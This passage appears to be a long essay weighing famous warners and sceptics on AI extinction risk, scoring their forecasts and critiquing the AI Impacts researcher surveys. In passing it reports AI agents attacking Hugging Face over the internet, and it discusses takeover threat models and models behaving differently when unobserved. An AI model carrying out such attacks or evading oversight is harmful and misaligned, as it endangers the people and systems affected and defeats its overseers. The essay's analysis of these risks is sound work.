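Noam Chomsky's best-known essay on AI, *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, 2023), argues that language models predict without explaining. It does not discuss extinction. Chomsky wrote it for The New York Times in March 2023 with Ian Roberts, another linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull, who directed AI at a technology company. They thought a language model could learn only that apples fall, whereas a person who drops an apple can say that it fell because of gravity and would not have fallen otherwise. They also thought a model could learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round, and they expected it to misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people.

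Chomsky and his two co-authors wrote that the day when machines surpass human minds "may come", and they feared that programs like ChatGPT would degrade science and ethics in the meantime. Futurism reported their essay under the headline *AI Isn't Coming For Us All, You Idiots* (Al-Sibai), which made Chomsky sound less worried than he was, whereas earlier headlines had exaggerated Hawking's fear.

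The harm a system can do depends on its capabilities, so the essay's claim that these programs lack understanding is not reassuring by itself. The model that Harris discussed in April 2026 could find long-hidden flaws in software. If it disabled a hospital's computers, the harm would be the same whether or not it could explain why apples fall. A lack of understanding would be reassuring only if it kept the programs from becoming very capable. Chomsky and his co-authors did believe in such a limit, and wrote of "ineradicable defects".

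Part of the essay supports the warnings about AI. Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, and it gave arguments for both sides but refused to choose, saying it had no moral beliefs. The three compared this response to the "banality of evil". If they were right, a much more capable program of the same kind would have great power and no conscience, which is close to what Bostrom fears.

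Chomsky had a stroke a few months after the essay appeared and has since had difficulty speaking. He does not seem to have taken a public position on extinction from AI in 2025 or 2026.

### Lanier and the people inside the machine

Jaron Lanier gave the talk that Edge published as *The Myth Of AI* in response to news stories about Musk and Hawking (Lanier, 2014). He thought that the people who longed for superior machines and the people who dreaded them had both reinvented religion, with a supreme being, an end of days and a priesthood that gets rich. His main example was automatic translation, which worked only because companies collected new examples every day from millions of human translators, who were not paid for them and were earning less and less. He argued that presenting the software as an intelligent creature made it easy to forget those translators.

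Lanier also offered a thought experiment about an AI takeover. Suppose somebody invents a cheap drone that can kill, and swarms of them start attacking people. He argued that it hardly matters whether teenagers or terrorists are sending them or an AI is. In his view, the trouble comes from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, so society should control the drones and stop worrying about the software.

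Lanier's advice is sensible for drones, but it requires people to know in advance which devices to control. A capable AI could use something that nobody was guarding. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so over the internet, without drones. It also matters who is behind an attack. Few teenagers want to murder strangers, and the police can arrest those who try, whereas software can be copied thousands of times. Lanier's argument also relied partly on the fact that no AI in 2014 was good enough to run a drone swarm.

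Russell replied on the same site. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to trust an eminent person who says something is impossible, but it gives no reason to think superintelligence is close. Russell acknowledged that it didn't prove AI would be the end of the world.

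In June 2026 Lanier was still arguing, on the StarTalk podcast, that there is nothing inside the "black box" but people. Boran (2026) recounted in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* that Lanier thought it natural for highly paid young men who believe they are the centre of the universe to think they are making God. His point about credit and pay is strong, but a system made entirely of people can still behave in ways none of them wants, as when a stock market crashes.

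### The cost of worrying

Pinker separately argues that talk of doom does harm, which would matter even if the danger were real. He told Russell that exaggerated fear had held back nuclear power, which could have done a lot to slow climate change, and that the accident at Three Mile Island had killed nobody. He also worried about clever people spending their careers on AI when they could be working on pandemics or nuclear war.

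Russell drew the opposite lesson from nuclear power. He thought the industry had lost public support because it gave too little attention to safety before Chernobyl, and that AI companies could make the same mistake. Both explanations may be partly right, since harmless and deadly accidents can both turn people against a technology.

Pinker objected most to the idea that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies any expense. By that logic, he said, we should prepare for the evolution of killer gerbils. Russell answered that if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding killer gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether this was wise. As with Bankman-Fried's bet, people can reject that logic and still worry about AI. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone now alive, about 8.2 billion people, the expected number of deaths is

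0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million,

without counting a single future person.

By 2023 Pinker was harsher. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that discussions of existential risk from AI were "unmoored" from psychology, biology and "real AI", and piled one dubious assumption on another. He was right that long arguments are weaker than they feel. If an argument has six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26% (0.8⁶). At 50% a step, it is less than 2%. But most people would not board a plane with a 2% chance of crashing, so Pinker needs to show that some of the steps are very unlikely, not just doubtful.

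In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined because he thought such debates were confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. He instead set out his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), which appeared on 26 September with the summary that the dangers of AI are real but "doomerism may be counterproductive". In his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Alexander agreed about debates and joked that he had proposed one only because California doesn't allow duels. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

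On 23 November, Pinker published another long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), about the difference between AI safety and AI doom. Four days later he was on Shermer's podcast, in an episode that questioned where precise-sounding estimates of extinction come from. He now puts more emphasis on the dangers he accepts than he did in 2018, but he still rejects the prediction of doom.

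### Who changed their minds

Neil deGrasse Tyson, the astrophysicist and television presenter, seems to have changed his view the most. InformationWeek's *DOS Won’t Hunt* reported that he told a conference AI needed some checks but dismissed the idea of mechanical overlords. In Fox News' *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'*, he was also fairly relaxed about jobs, because earlier technologies had destroyed whole industries and people had found other work. More recently he called for an international treaty against superintelligence, saying, according to TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal*, that this branch of AI "is lethal" and that "nobody should build it."

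This may be less of a reversal than it looks. Tyson was condemning one branch of AI, and someone can laugh at robot overlords in films and still fear a machine smarter than everyone. He also gave no reason for the change when he spoke about the treaty, so listeners learned little about the danger from his remarks. He heard a common argument for calm when he chaired a discussion for the American Museum of Natural History, which has posted its *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos*. A panellist named Rush said that ChatGPT was only a mathematical equation, so it was hard to imagine it being very dangerous, at least in the short term. Tyson compared the statistics in the program to the signals between neurons in a brain. The comparison weakens Rush's argument, because brains are dangerous enough to have started wars.

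Aaronson also changed his view. In his 2018 review, he considered AI a possible threat but thought more ordinary threats were much closer. By June 2022, he was taking a year away from quantum computing to work on safety at OpenAI. He described two reactions to something that grows fast, naming them after the pandemic. In "February 2020 mode", a serious person explains why the alarming forecast must be wrong, and in "March 2020 mode", the same person wonders why nobody prepared. He placed himself at about 26 February 2020.

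In 2020, Russell told Pinker that a former president of AI's main professional association had written that everyone thought Russell was "nuts" five years earlier, but that Russell had been right. These examples don't show how common such changes of mind are, because people who switch sides attract more notice than those who don't.

LeCun has not changed his position. In November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a cyberattack, a US senator called for urgent regulation. LeCun told the senator he was "being played" by people who wanted regulatory capture. Around the same time, LeCun was leaving Meta to start a company that works on a different kind of AI, because he doesn't believe language models can reach human-level intelligence.

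### What the sceptics know and what they stand to gain

The sceptics should face the same questions as Hawking and Musk.

| Speaker | Relevant expertise | Possible stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pinker | Psychology of language; research on the limits of early neural networks | His best-known books argue that the world is getting better |
| Chomsky | Theory of language | Programs that learn language from text alone are awkward for his theory of inborn grammar |
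| Lanier | Computer science; once chief scientist of a face-recognition company that Google bought | Works for Microsoft |
| LeCun | Helped to invent the methods behind today's AI | Worked for Meta until around the end of 2025, then founded an AI company |
| Tyson | Astrophysics; none in AI | None obvious |

LeCun knows the most about the technology and has had the most money at stake. Strict rules on AI would have hurt Meta, and his new company benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. He may well believe everything he says, as Amodei probably does, but their financial interests are a reason to discount what both say. LeCun's expertise can't settle the matter, since Hinton and Bengio are also experts and disagree with him.

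Pinker is better qualified than his critics sometimes allow. He spent years arguing that the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s could not properly handle even the past tense of verbs, which gave him reason to doubt their successors. It also gave him a position to defend, though in 2022 he admitted that the new networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do. *A detailed critique of one section* accuses him of misquoting sources and cherry-picking data in the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker answered a similar attack in Salon with *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True. Misquotation would be a good reason to check what he attributes to other people, but his argument about motives doesn't depend on any quotation.

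Chomsky's essay drew on his expertise when it discussed grammar, but he had no special knowledge of what a model could do to a computer network. Oceanit, where his co-author Watumull was director of AI, stood to gain a little from the attention and publicised the essay on the day it came out (Oceanit, 2023).

Fame helped the sceptics in the same way it helped those who warned of the danger. Naam's point about chip factories is one of the best in *Enlightenment Now*, and many readers must have come across it only because Pinker repeated it. Boran made a similar observation about StarTalk, where Tyson hosted Lanier. She wrote that almost everyone knows Tyson, but that she found Lanier more interesting.

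### One warner and one sceptic

Journalists often pair a sceptic with someone who warns about AI. The BBC paired Hawking with the sceptic Rollo Carpenter in 2014. In June 2023 the Munk Debates in Toronto set Bengio and Max Tegmark against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. When Alexander challenged Pinker, he received many offers from podcasters and debating societies before Pinker had answered.

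Giving opposing views equal attention misled people about climate change. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) found that just over half of the articles sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were warming the planet and the view that the warming was natural. Readers could easily have thought that scientists were evenly split, when nearly all of them agreed that people were the cause.

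AI experts really do disagree, so presenting two sides isn't false in the same way. But it misrepresents what a typical expert thinks. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, most thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Many researchers are therefore both hopeful and worried, and they don't obviously fit a programme that pairs a frightened guest with a dismissive one.

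Opinion writers sometimes leave out the experts' side. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called the prospect of extinction a story imposed by the AI industry, although Hawking and Bostrom had warned of it before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), Franzen did report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Franzen was more afraid of what people would do to each other with AI, which is reasonable but gives no reason to lower Hubinger's estimate.

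Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who once worked with Pinker on the limits of neural networks, told Cooper not to worry about that scenario. But he also defended Coxon against false claims about his career, and separated what Coxon was in a position to know from what he was guessing. Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, so he could say what people there believed, but he had no such authority on whether humanity would survive until 2031. Marcus complained that the media rarely make this distinction. It is more useful than balance, and reporters could apply it to sceptics too, since Pinker can speak with authority about how human motives evolved but not about whether a company's safeguards will hold.

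Presenting people as opponents can also hide how much they agree. Late in their 2020 conversation, Russell told Pinker he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because we would probably get some early warnings and act on them. Pinker said he favoured anticipating failures and testing systems before using them. Russell compared himself and Pinker to forecasters who both expect a sunny day tomorrow but disagree about how to make sure of it.

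## How accurate the famous claims have been

Famous people who talk about AI seldom have their claims checked against what happened, because most of them don't say what will happen by when, and few listeners remember the date if they do.

### Which claims anyone can score yet

Anyone can check a dated forecast once the date has passed. Musk made one in 2020, when he told The New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years. *The pandering platitudes of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022) quotes this as an example of Silicon Valley's faith in computers.

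A statement about existing systems or research is easier to check than a prediction, since the evidence is already available. Pinker made such a statement in 2018, when he wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, as did Harari when he told newspaper readers what a survey had found.

Sam Harris warned that if we build machines far more capable than people, "the slightest divergence" between their goals and ours could destroy us. Nobody has built such a machine, so events can't yet show whether he was right, although readers can look for gaps in his reasoning.

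Probability estimates are the hardest claims to score. Musk has put the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 10 to 20%, which is compatible with either outcome. Researchers normally score a forecaster by collecting many estimates and checking whether, for instance, about 15% of the events given a 15% chance happened. They can't do this for human extinction because it can happen only once.

Readers can still compare two people who gave different probabilities to the same event. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both work on alignment, disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16% and Christiano put it below 8%. At the 2025 contest, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome at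 least twice the probability that Christiano had, a listener who had trusted them equally about the speed of AI should now favour Yudkowsky by at least 2 to 1. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts the medal as a hit for Yudkowsky, which is generous because he had committed in the bet only to a figure above 16%.

### The scores

In the table below, words in quotation marks are the speaker's own and the rest is paraphrase. The due date is the latest date the speaker gave. A prediction with timing as vague as "a few years" counts neither for nor against the speaker, whichever side made it.

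| Speaker | Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Something seriously dangerous will happen within five years, or ten at most | November 2014 | November 2024 | Missed |
| Musk | AI will be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | 2020 | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk | AI will be smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 and within two years | April 2024 | April 2026 | Missed |
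| Musk | The chance of catastrophe is 10 to 20% | 2024 | None | Impossible to score |
| Hawking | Hardly anyone outside a few nonprofits does serious research on the risks | May 2014 | When made | Broadly right |
| Hawking | Computers will probably overtake people within 100 years | 2018 | 2118 | Open |
| Harris | People will keep improving their intelligent machines | 2016 | None | Right so far |
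| Harris | "The slightest divergence" in goals could destroy us | 2016 | After superintelligence | Condition not met |
| Harari | Half of over 700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar | March 2023 | When made | Partly right |
| Harari | AI will very likely "eat up all of human culture" within a few years | September 2023 | Unclear | Too vague to score |
| Harari | AI could quite plausibly surpass people and take control within ten years | August 2026 | 2036 | Open |
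| Carpenter | People will stay in charge for a "decently long time" | December 2014 | Unclear | Right so far |
| Pinker | He knows of no projects to build artificial general intelligence | 2018 | When made | Wrong |
| LeCun | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | January 2022 | None | Wrong by 2023 |
| Chomsky | A language model may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" | March 2023 | When made | Wrong: chatbots read it correctly |
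| Marcus | A forecast of major AI discoveries in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | After July 2025 | Unclear | Wrong by autumn 2026 |

Musk missed all three of his dated forecasts. He made the first in a message that appeared briefly on the website Edge, in reply to Lanier's essay there. Its ten-year window ended in November 2024, 20 months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Musk is read as claiming only that there was a "risk" of something dangerous, which can exist without an accident, then nothing that happened could have shown he was wrong, and he would deserve no credit either.

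Musk's forecast of April 2024, that AI would be smarter than anyone within two years, was closer. When the two years ended, the best models had only just reached an 80% success rate on tasks that take a skilled person three hours, which is impressive but well short of what he predicted. Five months later, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing fluids that carries a million-dollar prize. In mathematics, taking Musk's date at face value would have prepared someone better than ignoring it.

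Most of the sceptics' errors were claims about what AI could not do. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed, because nobody writes down something so obvious. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that AI programs "may well" misinterpret the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which they thought illustrated a permanent defect. Later models do not have trouble with the sentence.

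A claim that AI will never do something is risky, because one counterexample refutes it and thousands of engineers are trying to produce one. Predictions like Musk's, that AI will do something by a given date, fail whenever progress is slower than expected. The warners have therefore tended to name dates that were too early, while the sceptics have tended to underestimate what AI could do.

The sceptics have been more accurate about how much would change outside the laboratory. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for a good while, and twelve years later they still are. AI Forecast Ledger lists LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away as pending. The table is not a fair sample of anyone's opinions, because people remember striking claims better than cautious ones.

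### The survey of AI researchers

In March 2023, Harari, Tristan Harris and Raskin asked readers of The New York Times whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing. They wrote that in a 2022 survey of over 700 "top academics and researchers" behind the leading AI companies, half put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 10% or more. The following month, Stuff's *Hold your AI horses experts warn* (2023) repeated both the figure and the plane analogy.

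The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two large machine learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 responses (17%), some of them incomplete.

Only 162 people answered the question that Harari and his co-authors used. It asked how likely they thought it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half of them, 81 people, said 10% or more. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* gives the response rate as 4%, which is 162 divided by the number of people contacted.

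That calculation is unfair to the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who has led all of these surveys, explains that the group shows most questions to only some respondents, chosen at random, so that it can ask more questions. The others didn't skip the question, since they never saw it. In the 2023 survey, which used nearly the same method, people answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. A random 162 people should represent all 738 fairly well, with a margin of error of

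1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 162) ≈ 8 percentage points.

Harari and his co-authors made two other mistakes. The survey went to researchers who had published conference papers, whether or not they worked for a leading company, so "behind the leading AI companies" was wrong. They also used the question that produced the most alarming answer. Another random group of 149 people estimated the chance that "future AI advances" would cause the same outcomes, and their median was 5%, compared with 10% for loss of control. It would be inconsistent for one person to give both answers, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that the gap may exist because different people answered the two questions. A more general question about "extremely bad" long-run effects also had a median of 5%, with 48% of people answering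 10% or more and 25% answering zero.

People who didn't reply are a bigger problem than people who didn't see the question. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered below 10%, the share of those invited who said 10% or more would be only about

0.5 × 17% ≈ 9%.

If all the researchers who did not answer would have said 10% or more, the share would be about 91%. The true figure is probably much nearer the middle of the range, but the survey could not establish that it was "half of AI researchers".

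### Later and larger surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, sending about 20,000 invitations to authors from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that 15% of the people reached replied, 2,778 researchers in all. The share who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51%, so Harari's "half" is near the top of the range. On the question that Kestin and Soares borrowed for Harvard, the 1,321 researchers who answered had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

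People who already feared AI may have been more likely to take part, but that can't explain the median of 5%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who had thought about the subject only a little or hardly at all.

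Other researchers objected to the survey's questions and sample. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey and declined to take it. He noted that some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and she suspected that junior people with less email were more likely to reply.

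Scientific American also raised the issue of funding, since AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction. In the *FAQ* she adds that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. This is only partly reassuring if the available donors tend to share a view. But it is hard to see how they could have affected the answers of thousands of strangers, except through the choice of questions.

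Dietterich's best point was that people don't analyse risk carefully when they fill in a survey. AI Impacts told respondents in 2022 that the questionnaire would take about 15 minutes, and asked for their "best guesses". Many experts also lacked relevant knowledge. In the survey of 111 AI experts behind *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 63% either had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the technical term for Omohundro's point about survival and resources, which is one of the main arguments for fearing AI, and a researcher can be excellent at building AI systems without having considered it.

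The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called the comparison with a plane "wildly misleading" because aircraft engineers can base an estimate on well-understood physics and a great deal of data, whereas he regarded the estimates about AI as made-up numbers. He is right that the engineers' estimates deserve more trust. But passengers would still have reason to worry if engineers had no good way of working out whether the plane would crash. Grace defends the surveys by arguing that even rough guesses are enough to disprove the old claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

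AI researchers appeared less alarmed in a survey that asked a different question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024, in which researchers were asked to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment or control, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. The survey also found that 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or roughly equalled the risks.

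O'Donovan and colleagues consider this a corrective to the focus on extinction, and it does correct the impression that AI researchers think about little else. But it doesn't contradict the earlier surveys, just as a homeowner may think there is a 5% chance that a flood will one day destroy her house and still worry most about the mortgage. The survey also had a lower response rate than the earlier ones. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, but they analysed responses from about 4% of the 99,516 people they invited.

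By late 2026 researchers seemed more worried, or at least more willing to act. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. Two months earlier, Coxon's resignation post had passed 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that millions of people learned that week that leading researchers routinely estimate the odds of extinction, at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Most of those estimates came from individuals who had chosen to speak, so they were a poor guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The surveys have faults, but they are a better guide.

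### How experts and superforecasters did

Musk's forecasts look less reckless when compared with other people's. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored predictions from the previous 18 months, including his own. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd reckoned that someone who expected whatever those companies' heads promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

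| What people were forecasting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
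| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most forecasters but was still far too cautious about mathematics, giving AI a 7% chance of such a breakthrough by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in the forecast that Marcus dismissed.

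Part of Todd's explanation is that on many tests AI improves by a roughly constant factor, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A score that doubles every six months goes from 2% to 4% in the first half-year, which looks negligible, and reaches 64% two years later. A forecaster who expects it to keep gaining two points every six months will guess far too low. Todd also didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

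Forecasts over a single year were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on a test called Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. Nearly all of Todd's examples covered longer periods, which give a small error about the rate of growth more time to compound.

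Todd has a stake in the result because he co-founded 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that encourages people to work on the dangers of AI, and his conclusion supports that advice. But he also reported where the optimists had gone wrong. His own forecast for the revenue of frontier AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may be too high. Most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

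AI Forecast Ledger's grades seem to conflict with Todd's. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, it marked four as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The grades differ mostly because the site marks a forecast as missed if it comes true a year late, whereas Todd counts it as nearly right. The site's method is better for judging how accurate a speaker's dates are, and Todd's for deciding whom to listen to about the general direction.

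The site also marks Geoffrey Hinton as wrong for saying in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. This shows that his advice was bad, but it doesn't disprove his claim about performance, since a hospital may keep its radiologists even if a program reads scans better. Still, Hinton was one of the best-qualified people in the field, and he misjudged how quickly deep learning would change radiologists' work.

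Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date was 2060. If such AI arrives in 2030, Musk's 2020 forecast of 2025 will have been five years too early, and the researchers' 2047 estimate 17 years too late.

Musk wouldn't necessarily deserve much credit if one of his predictions proved nearly right. In 2014 he expected danger within five or ten years, in 2020 he expected much smarter machines in less than five, and in 2024 he expected them within two. Anyone who keeps predicting that something will happen soon will eventually be nearly right if it happens at all. The researchers at least changed their estimate by a stated amount when new evidence came in, though not by enough.

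### Progress and catastrophe

It is tempting to conclude that the people who were right about AI's progress are also right about its dangers. But fast progress bears directly on only one part of the warning. The chance of a catastrophe from superintelligence is

chance that people build it × chance of catastrophe if they do.

Suppose a reader thought in 2020 that there was a 40% chance of people building superintelligence this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they did. Her overall estimate of catastrophe was 4%. If progress since then has raised the first figure to 90%, her overall estimate should rise to 9%. However fast AI improves, that estimate can't exceed 10% unless she also has reason to raise the second figure.

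Speed could change the second figure indirectly, by leaving less time for safety work. Otherwise she needs evidence that a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem doesn't provide, such as whether engineers can give a system the goals they intend and whether it still behaves well when it isn't being watched.

The sceptics' mistakes weaken some of their arguments more than others. Someone who felt safe because they believed language models' defects were permanent has lost much of that reassurance. Pinker's argument that an intelligent machine need not want power is no weaker, because it never depended on machines remaining unintelligent.

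The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weaker evidence against the warnings than it might seem. If a doctor tells a man that a bee sting could kill him, a summer without stings doesn't show that she was wrong. People who warned about superintelligence and people who saw no danger both expected the years before its arrival to be fairly calm.

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the view that superintelligence would be catastrophic. If the world had a 98% chance of reaching December 2026 without a catastrophe under that view, and a 100% chance under the opposite view, then reaching that date lowers her odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.245, and her estimate to 19.7%. If a warner had instead said there was a 50% chance of catastrophe by then, a reader who gave his view the same 20% should lower her odds to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and her estimate to about 11%. Years without a catastrophe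 should therefore count much more against Musk's 2014 message than against Harris's talk.

People who warn about AI can always say that the machines aren't capable enough yet, which could become an excuse. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance what they expect to see in weaker systems. People should lower their estimates of the risk if models become far more capable over the next few years and also easier to correct, even when the models have no reason to think anyone is testing them. If models become harder to correct as they improve, sceptics should raise their estimates.

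Smaller disasters are easier to forecast and score. In a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked for the probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%. The median superforecaster gave 70%, although superforecasters had been among the slowest in Todd's scoring to see how quickly AI would improve. Fifty deaths is far from extinction, and a single bus or plane crash could cause that many, but the criteria are specific enough that the forecast can be checked in 2051.
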